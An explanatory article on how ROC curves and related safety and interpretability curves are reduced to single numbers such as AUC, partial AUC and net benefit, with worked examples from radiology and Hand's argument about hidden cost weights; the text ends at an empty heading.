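# Single-number summaries of safety and interpretability curves, and what they conceal

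## How a curve becomes one number

Many evaluations in medicine and artificial intelligence (AI) produce a curve. When doctors lower the threshold for a positive result, a cancer screening test catches more tumours but also flags more healthy people. Plotting tumours caught against healthy people flagged gives a curve. Engineers who build monitors to catch misbehaviour by AI systems plot the same trade-off. Other AI curves have different axes. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, plot how much of a network's performance a small part of it can reproduce as they enlarge that part. Evaluators plot how often an AI system succeeds at tasks against how long those tasks take a person.

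A single number usually replaces the curve in abstracts, rankings and safety decisions. This makes results easy to compare but discards information, and people with different needs may want different parts of what is lost. Researchers in diagnostic medicine have argued about this for decades, mostly over the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which originated in signal detection theory.

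### From scores to a curve

Most tests give each case a score and flag every case at or above a threshold. Two rates describe how well this works. The true positive rate, called sensitivity in medicine and often recall in machine learning, is the share of real positives that the test flags. The false positive rate is the share of real negatives that it flags, or one minus the specificity. Lowering the threshold raises both rates because the test flags more real positives and more real negatives.

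*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) works through an example from radiology. One reader rated CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems on a scale from 1, definitely normal, to 5, definitely abnormal. Of these patients, 51 were actually abnormal and 58 were normal. If only scans rated 5 are flagged, the reader catches 33 of the 51 abnormal cases and wrongly flags 2 of the 58 normal ones, so the true positive rate is 0.65 and the false positive rate is 0.03. Flagging the 4s as well raises the rates to 0.86 and 0.22, adding the 3s raises them to 0.90 and 0.33, and adding the 2s raises them to 0.94 and 0.43. Both rates are 0 if no one is flagged and 1 if everyone is. The reader's ROC curve is the line joining these pairs of rates, plotted with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis. A hospital that acts on the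 ratings has to choose one threshold, and the pair of rates at that threshold is its operating point.

The usual summary is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for guesswork. The AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative, with a tie counting as half. The CT data contain 51 × 58 = 2,958 pairs of one abnormal and one normal scan. Counting ties as halves, the reader ranked the abnormal scan higher in 2,642 of them, a fraction of 0.893, which is exactly the area under the joined-up points.

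The area under an ROC curve equals the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. *Some proofs on ROC curves* gives the integral that shows this. If the threshold is set at one negative case's score, the share of positives that score higher is the true positive rate, which is the height of the curve at that threshold. Averaging this height over all the negatives gives the chance of ranking a random pair correctly. It also gives the area, because each negative takes up an equal slice of the horizontal axis.

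The AUC doesn't depend on where the threshold is set, how common the condition is or how serious an error is. That is much of its appeal, since, as Hand points out in *Evaluating diagnostic tests*, everyone who works from the same data gets the same figure. But a clinic has to decide about each person who comes in, not pick out the sick patient from a pair in which the other is healthy.

### Area, average, fixed point

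The area under the curve (AUC) is one of three common ways to reduce a curve to one number. It is the average true positive rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, each counted equally. Halpern, Albert and colleagues object in *Comparison of Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* that the area therefore includes parts of the curve that have no practical relevance. Some researchers calculate the area under only a chosen part of the curve, which is called the partial AUC.

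A plain average is the mean of the curve's height at a handful of settings. The choice of settings determines how much each part of the curve counts, often without anyone intending it. For a curve measured at sizes 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, three of the five readings come from the lowest quarter of the range.

The third method reads the curve at one fixed point, such as the true positive rate where the false positive rate is 1%, or the setting at which a success rate falls below 50%. The result describes something a user could do, but the fixed point may suit one test and not another. Hand imagines two tests that both have a false positive rate of 0.10 when their true positive rate is 0.80. The first can reach a true positive rate of 0.85 only if its false positive rate rises to 0.90. The second can reach 0.95 with a false positive rate of just 0.11. Anyone would prefer the second test, but comparing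 the two at a true positive rate of 0.80 shows no difference.

### What the errors cost

To say which operating point is best, one has to say how bad each error is. Let prevalence be the share of cases that are really positive where the test is in use. The expected loss per case is then

prevalence × cost of a miss × (1 − true positive rate) + (1 − prevalence) × cost of a false alarm × false positive rate.

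The first half is the damage from misses and the second the damage from false alarms. Provost and Fawcett, in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, use this formula to draw lines across the ROC plot along which the loss stays constant. Two operating points lie on the same line if the extra detections at one of them exactly pay for its extra false alarms. All such lines are parallel, and their slope is

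((1 − prevalence) × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (prevalence × cost of a miss).

Provost and Fawcett give an example in which negatives outnumber positives five to one. If the two errors are equally bad, the slope is 5, so a one-point rise in the false positive rate is worthwhile only if the true positive rate rises by at least five points. If a miss is 25 times as bad as a false alarm, the slope drops to 1/5, and a threshold that flags far more cases makes sense. The best operating point is where a line of the right slope, moved down from the top left corner (a perfect test), first touches the curve. The textbook chapter *Continuous diagnostic tests* applies this method to a gene-expression test for ovarian cancer. With a prevalence of 10% and a false alarm a tenth as bad as a miss, the slope is 0.9, and the line touches the curve at a true positive rate of 0.70 and a false positive rate of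 0.13.

The choice of threshold depends only on the slope. To weigh the two errors, a user only needs to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. A tenfold rise in that number changes the slope by the same factor as a tenfold rise in the odds that a case is positive.

The best operating points of two tests can be far apart. Halpern and colleagues reanalysed published readings of head CT scans, made with and without the patient's clinical history. At a slope of 0.1, the best operating point had a false positive rate of 0.18 for readings with the history and 0.56 for readings without it. Comparing the two at the same false positive rate would assess at least one of them at a point no sensible user would choose. Using the best points instead of the AUC also changed the conclusion slightly. The AUCs were 0.986 and 0.939, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance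 (p = 0.06), while the difference in loss at the best points was significant at slopes from 0.1 to 1.5.

Some summaries imply a slope without stating it. Youden's index, a common rule for picking a threshold, maximises the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which fixes the slope at 1. *Continuous diagnostic tests* warns that this gives the two rates equal importance and ignores prevalence. For a condition that affects one case in a thousand, using the index means treating a miss as 999 times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting may be right, but people can adopt it without realising.

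### When costs do not matter

One ROC curve dominates another if it is at least as high at every false positive rate and higher somewhere. *The VOROS* (2024) notes that if both curves consist of straight segments, comparing them at the corners is enough. The upper curve never gives a higher loss, whatever the prevalence and the cost ratio, because for any point a user might pick on the lower curve, it offers at least as many detections for the same number of false alarms.

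The general theory behind this comes from the statistician David Blackwell, whose *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) considers any procedure whose outcome depends, with some randomness, on a hidden state of the world. Following a definition by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he called one experiment more informative than another if, in every decision problem, any pattern of expected losses achievable by someone who sees the second is also achievable by someone who sees the first. This condition is very demanding because it covers every set of actions and stakes. For two hidden states, such as sick and healthy, Blackwell proved that it holds exactly when the second experiment amounts to the first plus noise. *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) describes this noise as a garbling, which produces the second experiment's outcomes by randomly scrambling the first's, without using the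 hidden state.

Suppose a test flags 90% of the sick and 6% of the healthy. Discarding a third of its alarms at random lowers those rates to 60% and 4%. A rival test with those lower rates is therefore no more useful than the first test with a third of its alarms discarded, even though the rival raises fewer false alarms. Anyone with the first test can match the rival's rates when that is useful, but someone with only the rival's results can't recover the alarms that the first test would have raised.

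Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that with two states, the various ways of comparing experiments all agree and can be expressed using errors of the first and second kinds (false alarms and misses). An ROC curve shows the tradeoff between these errors. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) states that with two hypotheses, dominance between ROC curves implies dominance in Blackwell's sense.

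Curves from real data often have dents. A user can reach any point on the straight line between two operating points by flipping a weighted coin to choose between them, so a fair comparison of two curves first bridges the dents with straight lines. If the curves still cross, each test is better for some users, and no ranking of the two holds for everyone.

Blackwell's own example suggests how easily comparability fails. A statistician wants to know whether two traits occur independently in a population or overlap to some other known degree. The statistician can sample from people with the first trait, people without it, people with the second trait or people without the second. Sampling from the rarest of these four groups is best for every purpose. But if people with the first trait are the rarest, then, outside special cases, the choice between sampling people with the second trait and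 people without it depends on what the statistician stands to lose.

### Two tests that cross

In an invented example, test A's ROC curve joins the points (0, 0), (0.01, 0.60), (0.20, 0.75) and (1, 1), with the false positive rate first in each pair. Test B's curve joins (0, 0), (0.01, 0.20), (0.20, 0.95) and (1, 1). A is much better at low false positive rates and B is much better at higher ones, with the curves crossing at a false positive rate of about 0.14. Adding up the area under each segment gives an AUC of 0.83 for A and 0.89 for B.

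In the table, both are applied to 100,000 cases, of which 100 are actually positive. A false alarm counts as one unit of loss, and a miss counts first as 100 units and then as 1,000.

| Operating point | Misses | False alarms | Loss if a miss costs 100 | Loss if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, strict (0.01, 0.60) | 40 | 999 | 4,999 | 40,999 |
| A, loose (0.20, 0.75) | 25 | 19,980 | 22,480 | 44,980 |
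| B, strict (0.01, 0.20) | 80 | 999 | 8,999 | 80,999 |
| B, loose (0.20, 0.95) | 5 | 19,980 | 20,480 | 24,980 |

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the best choice is A at its strict threshold, with a loss of 4,999 against 8,999 for the best that B can do. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the best choice is B at its loose threshold, with a loss of 24,980 against 40,999 for A. The best choice switches from A to B when a miss is about 542 times as bad as a false alarm. Below a ratio of about 17, flagging nobody gives a lower loss than either test, and above about 16,000, flagging everyone does.

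Prevalence can also change whether A or B wins. If a miss still counts as much as 100 false alarms but 1,000 of the 100,000 cases are now positive, A's lowest loss is 40,990 and B's is 24,800, so B wins under the same weighting that favoured A before.

The AUC ranks B above A in all of these situations. Up to a false positive rate of 0.20, A has the larger area, 0.131 against 0.110. B's entire lead comes from the remaining four fifths of the axis, where a user would raise more than 20,000 alarms to find 100 positives. Comparing the curves at a fixed false positive rate is no more neutral, because the result depends on the rate chosen. A has the higher true positive rate at 1% (0.60 against 0.20), and B has the higher one at 20% (0.95 against 0.75). *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) gives a similar case, in which the curve with the visibly larger area belongs to the classifier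 with the lower utility. Provost and Fawcett think the criticism applies to any single-number measure. Hand goes further and argues that the AUC weighs false positives and false negatives differently for different tests, an objection that applies even when curves don't cross.

Two tests can also have the same area but suit different uses. Provost and Fawcett imagine two programs that each rank 100 cases, half of them positive. The first puts 20 of the positives at the top and orders the rest at random. The second puts 20 of the negatives at the bottom and orders the rest at random. Both have an AUC of 0.70. The first program is better for an investigator who has time to check fewer than 50 cases, and the second is better for one who can check more.

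Curves appear to cross often in practice. Provost and Fawcett reviewed Andrew Bradley's earlier comparison of six learning algorithms on six medical data sets and found no data set on which one algorithm's curve dominated the rest. In their own work with Ron Kohavi, one algorithm dominated on only one of ten public data sets. On a set of satellite images, the best algorithm changed six times as the slope increased from zero. Some of these crossings were narrow, and with finite test data a narrow crossing may be noise, so the counts probably overstate how often the choice of test depends on costs.

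Provost and Fawcett's remedy is to keep every classifier that is best for some combination of costs and prevalence, then choose among them once those are known. In the invented example, this means keeping A's strict threshold and B's loose one. A user who randomly sent half the cases to each would get a true positive rate of 0.775 at a false positive rate of 0.105. At that false positive rate, A alone has a true positive rate of 0.675 and B alone 0.575.

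## CT scans of the colon and the case for net benefit

Radiologists use CT colonography, a CT scan of the colon, to find polyps, the growths from which bowel cancer develops. A patient with a positive scan then has a colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the whole colon and removes any polyps. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on the scan. Radiologists who use it tend to find more patients with polyps but also raise more false alarms, so judging the software means weighing one change against the other.

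When a British group tested one such program for US approval, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required the AUC as the main outcome. In *Disadvantages of using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve*, Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015) draw on two studies to explain what went wrong and propose a different measure, net benefit. In the first, ten radiologists new to colonography read the scans of 107 patients, 60 of whom had polyps, once without the software and once with it, two months apart. In the second, 16 experienced radiologists read the scans of 112 patients, 56 of whom had polyps.

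*Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* (Mallett, Halligan and colleagues, 2014) found no clear relation in the first study between the change in a radiologist's AUC and the change in how many patients that radiologist diagnosed correctly. With the software, one reader's true positive rate rose by 22 percentage points and the false positive rate by 11, yet the AUC fell. Another reader had one of the largest gains in AUC despite finding no more patients with polyps than before and raising slightly fewer false alarms. Mallett and colleagues chose these readers as illustrations, so the two cases are little guide to how often such reversals happen.

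### Scores that radiologists don't give

An ROC curve needs a score for every patient. The ten radiologists were supposed to rate each suspected polyp from 1 to 100, giving 25 or more to confident findings and less to spots that probably weren't polyps. But a normal colon contains many spots that might be polyps but aren't, and the radiologists didn't have time to rate them all. They scored only what they believed to be polyps, usually with high confidence, and the statisticians entered a zero for each patient without a score.

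Zero became the most common score for every reader. Mallett and colleagues compare the scores to rainfall records, which have many days with no rain and a spread of amounts for the wet days. The standard programs for fitting ROC curves assume that scores follow a bell curve, or can be rescaled to follow one, but no rescaling can turn a spike at zero into part of a bell curve. A better scan also can't lower the score of a healthy patient who already has a zero. Depending on the reader, only 15% to 47% of the patients affected the shape of the curve.

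The remaining scores probably did not measure confidence, since larger polyps got higher scores. In earlier work that Halligan and colleagues cite, radiologists gave ten different explanations of "high confidence", including a good image and a familiar-looking finding. Some researchers suggest training readers to use the whole scale, but readers trained to give scores that suit a statistical program may no longer behave as they do in a clinic, where they have to say yes or no.

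### Area without data

The radiologists raised few false alarms, with the median reader wrongly flagging 2 patients without the software. All the real data therefore lay near the left edge of the ROC plot, and a program extrapolated the rest of the curve.

Suppose a reader finds half of the patients with polyps and wrongly flags 2 of the 47 healthy ones. The last measured point on the curve then has a false positive rate of 0.04 and a true positive rate of 0.50. Drawing a straight line from that point to the top right corner gives an AUC of 0.73, of which 0.72 lies to the right of the point. A curve that rose steeply after the point would give a much larger area from the same readings.

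This happened with the real readers. One reader's AUC was 0.74 when calculated by counting correctly ranked pairs, 0.92 with one curve-fitting program and 0.95 with another. For a second reader, the same three methods gave 0.59, 0.47 and 0.64, so one program's result was below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Published comparisons of two imaging tests typically find a difference in AUC of around 0.07, much smaller than these gaps between methods.

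Mallett and colleagues also changed the scores of one reader, who had an AUC of 0.84 and had wrongly flagged two healthy patients with scores of 40 and 50. When the researchers raised both scores to 70, making the errors worse, the AUC rose to 0.96. Raising a healthy patient's score can never increase the share of pairs ranked correctly, which is the usual definition of the AUC, so the whole increase came from the fitted curve.

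These problems are serious in studies where people search images for something that may not be there. They are not inherent in the AUC, and a program that outputs a probability for every patient largely avoids them. Halligan and colleagues also object more generally that the AUC covers thresholds no clinic would use and ignores the relative harms of false positives and false negatives.

### Net benefit

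Let W be the cost ratio, the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. The net benefit per person tested is

prevalence × true positive rate − (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate ÷ W.

Net benefit is measured in true positives, so a net benefit of 0.10 is equivalent to finding 10 real cases among 100 people with no false alarms. Ranking tests by net benefit gives the same order as ranking them by expected loss, because the loss, counted in misses, is the prevalence minus the net benefit.

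Halligan and colleagues compare reading with and without the software, and they divide by the prevalence. In terms of the two rates used here, their formula is

change in true positive rate − change in false positive rate × (1 ÷ W) × (1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence.

In the second study, consulting the software after reading each scan alone raised radiologists' true positive rate by 7.0 percentage points and their false positive rate by 2.5, according to *Incremental benefit of computer-aided detection* (2011). The researchers set W at 3 after talking to clinical colleagues. Half of the patients had polyps, so the last factor in the formula is 1, and the net benefit is 7.0 − 2.5 ÷ 3 = 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 9.3), the figure that Halligan and colleagues report. This is equivalent to 6.2 extra detections per 100 patients with polyps, with no additional false positives.

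That result depends on the study's unusually high share of patients with polyps. At a prevalence of 25%, which the same group uses for screening, the net benefit falls to 4.5 points, and below about 10.6% it is negative. Halligan and colleagues say that an evaluation should use the prevalence of daily practice.

The 3 was also a guess, and it was low. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) asked patients and healthcare professionals to choose between a standard scan and one that would find 10 percentage points more of the real cases but raise more false alarms. The median of the 122 participants analysed accepted a 15-point rise in the false positive rate when the scan was for polyps and a 45-point rise when it was for cancer. The researchers calculate that these rises amount to 6 false alarms for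 each extra patient found to have polyps and 2,250 for each extra cancer found.

The second ratio is 375 times the first, mostly because cancer is so rare. Among 5,000 people screened, the better scan would find polyps in 125 more people but cancer in only one more. Participants accepted a rise in false alarms only three times as large for cancer as for polyps. They saw both percentages and counts, and anyone who went by the percentages would produce an enormous ratio for any rare disease. The figure for polyps is also slightly too high, because it applies the 15-point rise to all 5,000 people. Only the 3,750 without polyps can have false alarms, and counting only them gives 4.5.

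Participants also disagreed. The median for polyps was 22 among patients and 6 among professionals, and a quarter of all participants preferred the scan that found more cancers at every false positive rate offered. To find more cancers, the median participant would have let the false positive rate rise from 5% to 50%, far into the part of the curve that a radiologist might call irrelevant. This complicates the complaint about thresholds that no clinic would use.

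*Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)* (Boone, Mallett and colleagues, 2015) then applied the formula with W set to 6 and a prevalence of 25%, using the 102 patients whose scans appeared in both studies. This time the software's marks were visible from the start. Inexperienced readers' true positive rate rose from 39.1% to 53.2% and their false positive rate rose from 5.9% to 12.0%, for a net benefit of 11.2 points. For experienced readers, the net benefit was 3.2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

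Defenders of the AUC can fairly reply that if the ROC curves with and without the software coincide, the software has only made radiologists more willing to call something a polyp, which an instruction might have achieved for free. Mallett and colleagues answer that a microscope also changes what a pathologist can detect, and nobody dismisses it for that reason. The analogy doesn't settle the matter, because a microscope provides information that a lower threshold doesn't. Still, some of the gain does seem to be real. If the inexperienced readers had flagged extra patients at random until their false positive rate rose by the same 6.1 points, their true positive rate would have risen by about 4 points instead of 14. These studies did not test how those readers would have done without the software if told to be less strict.

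### Decision curves

A net benefit calculated at one cost ratio is still a single number, but its weighting is explicit. In 2006, Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed plotting net benefit over a range of weightings. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted a method more relevant to patients than the usual statistics and easier to use than a full decision analysis.

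The horizontal axis of a decision curve is the threshold probability, the lowest risk of disease at which a doctor or patient would choose to act. The threshold determines W, the number of needless procedures they would accept for each useful one, which equals (1 − threshold) ÷ threshold. Someone who would have a colonoscopy only at a polyp risk of 10% or more accepts nine needless procedures for each useful one, so W is 9. The plot also shows the net benefit of acting on everyone and of acting on no one; the latter is always zero.

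The table gives the net benefit per 1,000 people for the readers in Boone and colleagues' 2015 study, at four cost ratios and a prevalence of 25%. The figures are calculated from the published error rates.

| Strategy | W = 1 (threshold 50%) | W = 3 (25%) | W = 6 (14%) | W = 22 (4%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers alone | 54 | 83 | 90 | 96 |
| Inexperienced readers with software | 43 | 103 | 118 | 129 |
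| Experienced readers alone | 76 | 121 | 133 | 141 |
| Experienced readers with software | 68 | 126 | 141 | 151 |
| Colonoscopy for everyone | −500 | 0 | 125 | 216 |

The software lowers net benefit for both groups if a false alarm is as bad as a miss, and raises it at the other three ratios. The last row shows that at a ratio of 6, the one Boone and colleagues used, sending everyone straight to colonoscopy is better than having inexperienced readers use the software. At 22, the patients' own median, sending everyone to colonoscopy is better than every way of reading the scans. The formula for changes can't show this because it only compares one way of reading scans with another.

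The result is also sensitive to the assumptions behind it. Colonoscopy for everyone overtakes the inexperienced readers with software at a ratio of about 5.6, which lies between the published 6 and the corrected 4.5. The calculation counts polyps of any size and ignores the limited supply of colonoscopies and people who would refuse one. If only polyps of at least 6 mm count, at the same prevalence, inexperienced readers with software score 139 at a ratio of 6 and beat colonoscopy for everyone. A similar switch appears in *Second‐generation capsule endoscopy for the detection of colorectal polyps*, which simulates screening with a camera that patients swallow. The capsule was better than colonoscopy for everyone only above a threshold of 17.7%, which corresponds to a ratio of about 4.6.

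For a model that outputs probabilities, the threshold probability sets both the operating point and the weighting. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) test ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Of the 894 women in the test, 434 had a malignant tumour. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones. Its net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) ÷ 9 = 0.44, compared with 0.43 for advanced surgery on all the women. The model misses 20 cancers that surgery for all would have treated properly, but it spares 296 women with benign tumours an operation they don't need. Counting nine unnecessary operations as equal to one missed cancer, those 296 operations equal about 33 cancers, a net gain of 13. The model's AUC of 0.91 does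 not show how modest its advantage over operating on everyone is at this threshold.

Someone still has to decide which thresholds to plot. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* suggests asking doctors how many patients they would send for biopsy to find one cancer, and plots a range of thresholds because the answers are subjective. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, list as an advantage that the method needs no outside data on costs or preferences. The curve can be drawn without such data, but readers need at least a rough idea of the costs or preferences to interpret it.

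How much the exact cost ratio matters depends on the curves. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries agreed on risk thresholds from 5% to 40%, equivalent to cost ratios from 19 down to 1.5. The model had a higher net benefit than either default throughout that range, so nobody needed to be more precise. For colon screening, the middle half of the professionals gave ratios for polyps between 2 and 10, and the best strategy changes within that range. A decision curve can show this disagreement but can't resolve it. Researchers who have seen the curves can also abuse the method by choosing a range in which their own model does best.

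### Partial AUC

A smaller repair keeps the area but counts only part of it. Statisticians usually credit the partial AUC to Donna McClish, who published methods for it in 1989. Between false positive rates a and b, it is

partial AUC = ∫ₐᵇ TPR(x) dx,

where TPR(x) is the true positive rate at a false positive rate of x. Even a perfect test scores only b − a, so the raw figure is hard to interpret. Dividing it by b − a gives the average true positive rate over the chosen range. McClish's standardised form puts it back on the scale of the full AUC:

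½ × [1 + (partial AUC − m) ÷ (b − a − m)], with m = (b² − a²) ÷ 2.

Here m is the area that random guessing would give over the same range. Up to a false positive rate of 0.20, the invented tests A and B have partial areas of 0.131 and 0.110, which become 0.81 and 0.75.

Which test has the larger area depends on limits that someone chooses by hand. If the range starts at zero, A has the larger area for any upper limit below about 0.31, and B does for any limit above that. Mallett and colleagues warn that the choice can also change which radiologist looks best, and they see no good way to justify one limit for ten radiologists whose data end at different places. A limit doesn't remove the extrapolation either. With a range of 0 to 0.25, a program still fills in about five sixths of the range for a radiologist whose data stop at 0.04.

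The curves can also cross inside the limits. Between false positive rates of 0.10 and 0.20, B has a slightly larger area than A (0.075 against 0.071), but a user who needs a false positive rate of 0.10 would do better with A, which finds 67% of real cases against B's 56%. The area also leaves out performance just outside the limits. If the upper limit is 0.05, it does not include a test's jump to a true positive rate of 0.95 at a false positive rate of 0.06.

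Van Calster and colleagues reject the partial AUC for a more basic reason. Whether a test should have to find, say, at least 90% of cancers depends on the prevalence and on how many false alarms that would cause. A fixed limit on one error rate therefore doesn't follow from any judgment about how harmful each kind of error is. Halligan and colleagues think it is usually more practical to pick one clinically important threshold. The partial AUC seems easiest to defend when something outside the test sets the limits, such as the number of colonoscopies a hospital can perform, but even then it weights every false positive rate within those limits equally.

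### What remains for the AUC

Halligan and colleagues would still use the AUC early in a test's development, especially if the test doesn't rely on a reader's judgement. At that stage nobody may know where the test will be used or how much harm its errors will do, so a measure that ignores both can be useful. But they complain that most radiological research concerns tests that are ready for patients.

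Research on risk prediction models offers a different defence. In *ROC curves for clinical prediction models part 1*, Verbakel, Steyerberg and colleagues (2020) looked at 86 studies that tested such models on new data. Fifty-two printed an ROC curve without marking any thresholds, and only one marked several. Readers can't tell from an unmarked curve what happens to patients whose predicted risk is above, say, 20%. Verbakel and colleagues also simulated samples that all had an AUC of 0.75, and found that the shape of the curve varied considerably even with 500 patients. They conclude that the curve adds little to the AUC, and recommend reporting the AUC together with the true and false positive rates at clinically relevant thresholds.

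Their example shows why both are needed. They built a model to predict whether men treated for testicular cancer still had tumour tissue in their lymph nodes. Adding two blood markers raised the AUC from 0.77 to 0.80. At a risk threshold of 20%, the model caught 99% of the malignant cases with or without the markers, while the false positive rate fell from 93% to 84% with them, so most men with only benign tissue would still have surgery under either version.

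The advice to drop the curve fits models whose threshold follows from a stated weighting of false positives against false negatives, but it suits other tests less well. Someone who can set the threshold anywhere, and has enough data to trust the shape of the curve, can't tell from the AUC alone whether or where two curves cross.

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025) reviews 32 measures. It recommends that every report on a model that predicts a yes-or-no outcome include the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for people with and without the condition.

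A calibration plot compares predicted risks with how often the condition occurs. The AUC can't do this because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If ADNEX's probabilities were all divided by 100, no woman would reach the threshold for advanced surgery, yet the AUC would be the same. ADNEX did underestimate risk in the test data, where there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. *Decision curve analysis*, a paper on confidence intervals for net benefit, describes a comparison of two prostate cancer models in which only the one with the higher AUC (0.67 against 0.61) was poorly calibrated.

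In their guidance, Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC against the common criticism that it misleads when a condition is rare. They argue that it measures how well a model separates two groups and was never meant to measure the consequences of errors. They advise against replacing it with the partial AUC or the popular F1 score, which ignores true negatives, because both mix a statistical question with an unstated judgement about errors. But they also say that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, and that even good separation and calibration together don't justify using the model to make decisions about patients.

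## The hidden cost weights in the area under the ROC curve

David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London, argues that anyone who compares tests by AUC gives a weight to each kind of error, even if the AUC was never meant to measure how serious errors are. He also argues that this weight changes from one test to the next.

### Two measures with a fixed price

Some measures have a cost ratio that is easy to work out. The error rate, the share of all cases that a test gets wrong, counts a miss and a false alarm equally. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (Lombardo, Casoli and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can mislead when 20% of cases are positive and a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm. Out of 100 cases, one program calls everything negative, while another finds 15 of the 20 positives and raises 30 false alarms. The first has the lower error rate, 20%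 against 35%, but its errors cost as much as 180 false alarms, while the second's cost as much as 75. Error rates are still very common, and they made up about 97% of reported results in a meta-analysis cited in *Selecting a classification performance measure* (Hand, Christen and Ziyad, 2024).

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the true and false positive rates at any threshold, which is the highest value of Youden's index that a test can reach. According to Hand, it is the most popular measure for credit scorecards in the United States. Like Youden's index, it implies a cost ratio equal to the number of negatives per positive. Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, explains that this ratio makes missing every positive as costly as flagging every negative.

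If there are 1,000 honest card payments for every fraudulent one, a missed fraud counts as much as 1,000 false alarms. That weight may be roughly right, since a false alarm means a phone call from the bank and a missed fraud can cost thousands of dollars. But it comes from how rare fraud is, not from the sums at stake. If fraud became half as common, the weight would double.

### Hand's premises

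Hand's case against the AUC rests on four premises.

1. Correct results cost nothing, all misses are equally bad, and so are all false alarms.
2. A user who knows the cost ratio sets the threshold that gives the lowest expected loss.
3. Researchers often have to evaluate a test before anyone knows the cost ratio. They can then average the lowest loss over a range of plausible ratios, giving more weight to the likelier ones.
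4. How likely each ratio is depends on the disease and its treatment, not on the test. Missing a cancer is just as serious whichever test missed it.

Hand objects to comparing tests at one fixed sensitivity because users fit the threshold to the test. In the earlier example, his two tests tie at a sensitivity of 0.80, but only one can go higher without a large increase in false alarms. Suppose the prevalence is 10% and a miss is as bad as ten false alarms. At a sensitivity of 0.80, both tests have a loss of 290 per 1,000 people, counted in false alarms. Going higher cuts the better test's loss to 149 but raises the other's to 960, so a sensible user would go higher only with the better test. Hand describes the cost ratio as a belief about the problem and a fixed sensitivity as a choice about how to use the test. He makes an exception for a clinic that can treat only a set number of patients.

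### From the AUC to a set of cost ratios

Let c be the cost of a false alarm and 1 − c the cost of a miss, so the cost ratio W is (1 − c) ÷ c. This c is also the threshold probability on a decision curve.

If a share p of the cases with a given test score are really positive, flagging one of them costs (1 − p) × c on average, and not flagging it costs p × (1 − c). The two costs are equal when c = p. So if p rises with the score, a threshold at that score is best for a user whose c equals p. Each score therefore corresponds to one cost ratio.

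Now draw a case at random, use its score as the threshold, and give c the matching value p. With π for the prevalence, the loss is

c × (1 − π) × false positive rate + (1 − c) × π × (1 − true positive rate).

To average this over all cases, weight each score by how many cases have it. The number of cases with a score, multiplied by p, is the number of positives with that score. Multiplied by 1 − p, it is the number of negatives. The first half of the loss therefore becomes an average of the false positive rate over the scores of the positives, which is the chance that a random negative scores higher than a random positive. The second half becomes an average of the miss rate over the scores of the negatives, which is the chance that a random positive scores lower than a random negative. These are the same chance, 1 − AUC, and each is multiplied by π(1 − π), so

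average lowest loss = 2 × π × (1 − π) × (1 − AUC).

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, gives this formula. His later paper on diagnostic tests prints AUC where it should have 1 − AUC.

The CT readings that Hanley and McNeil used provide a convenient check. For each rating, the table shows the cost ratio at which flagging scans with that rating makes no difference to the loss, the weight the area under the curve gives that ratio, and the lowest loss possible at that ratio.

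| Rating | Abnormal scans | Normal scans | Cost ratio W | Weight | Lowest loss on all 109 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 2 | 0.06 | 32% | 2.9 |
| 4 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 20% | 10.0 |
| 2 or 3 | 4 | 12 | 3 | 15% | 8.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 33 | 11 | 33% | 4.8 |

The weighted average of the last column is 5.8, or 0.053 per scan. The formula gives the same result: 2 × 0.468 × 0.532 × 0.107 = 0.053. Almost a third of the weight falls on a cost ratio at which a false alarm is 16.5 times as bad as a miss, which few neurologists would accept.

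A second reader could look at the same scans and answer only yes or no, flagging 41 of the 51 abnormal scans and 1 of the 58 normal ones. This reader's AUC would also be 0.893, but 39% of the weight would now fall on a false alarm being 41 times as bad as a miss, and 61% on a miss being 5.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Only the way the reader scores the patients has changed; the patients and their illnesses are the same. Hand likens comparing such AUCs to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers.

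The two readers have equal AUCs, but which one does better depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the first reader's lowest loss is 20 errors and the second's is 11. If a miss is as bad as six false alarms, the first reader's lowest loss is 43 and the second's is 58.

Hand accepts that when one test's ROC curve dominates another's, every performance measure ranks the two tests the same way. The shifting weights can therefore reverse a ranking only when the curves cross. Otherwise they distort only the size of the gap between the tests.

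### The osteoporosis questionnaire

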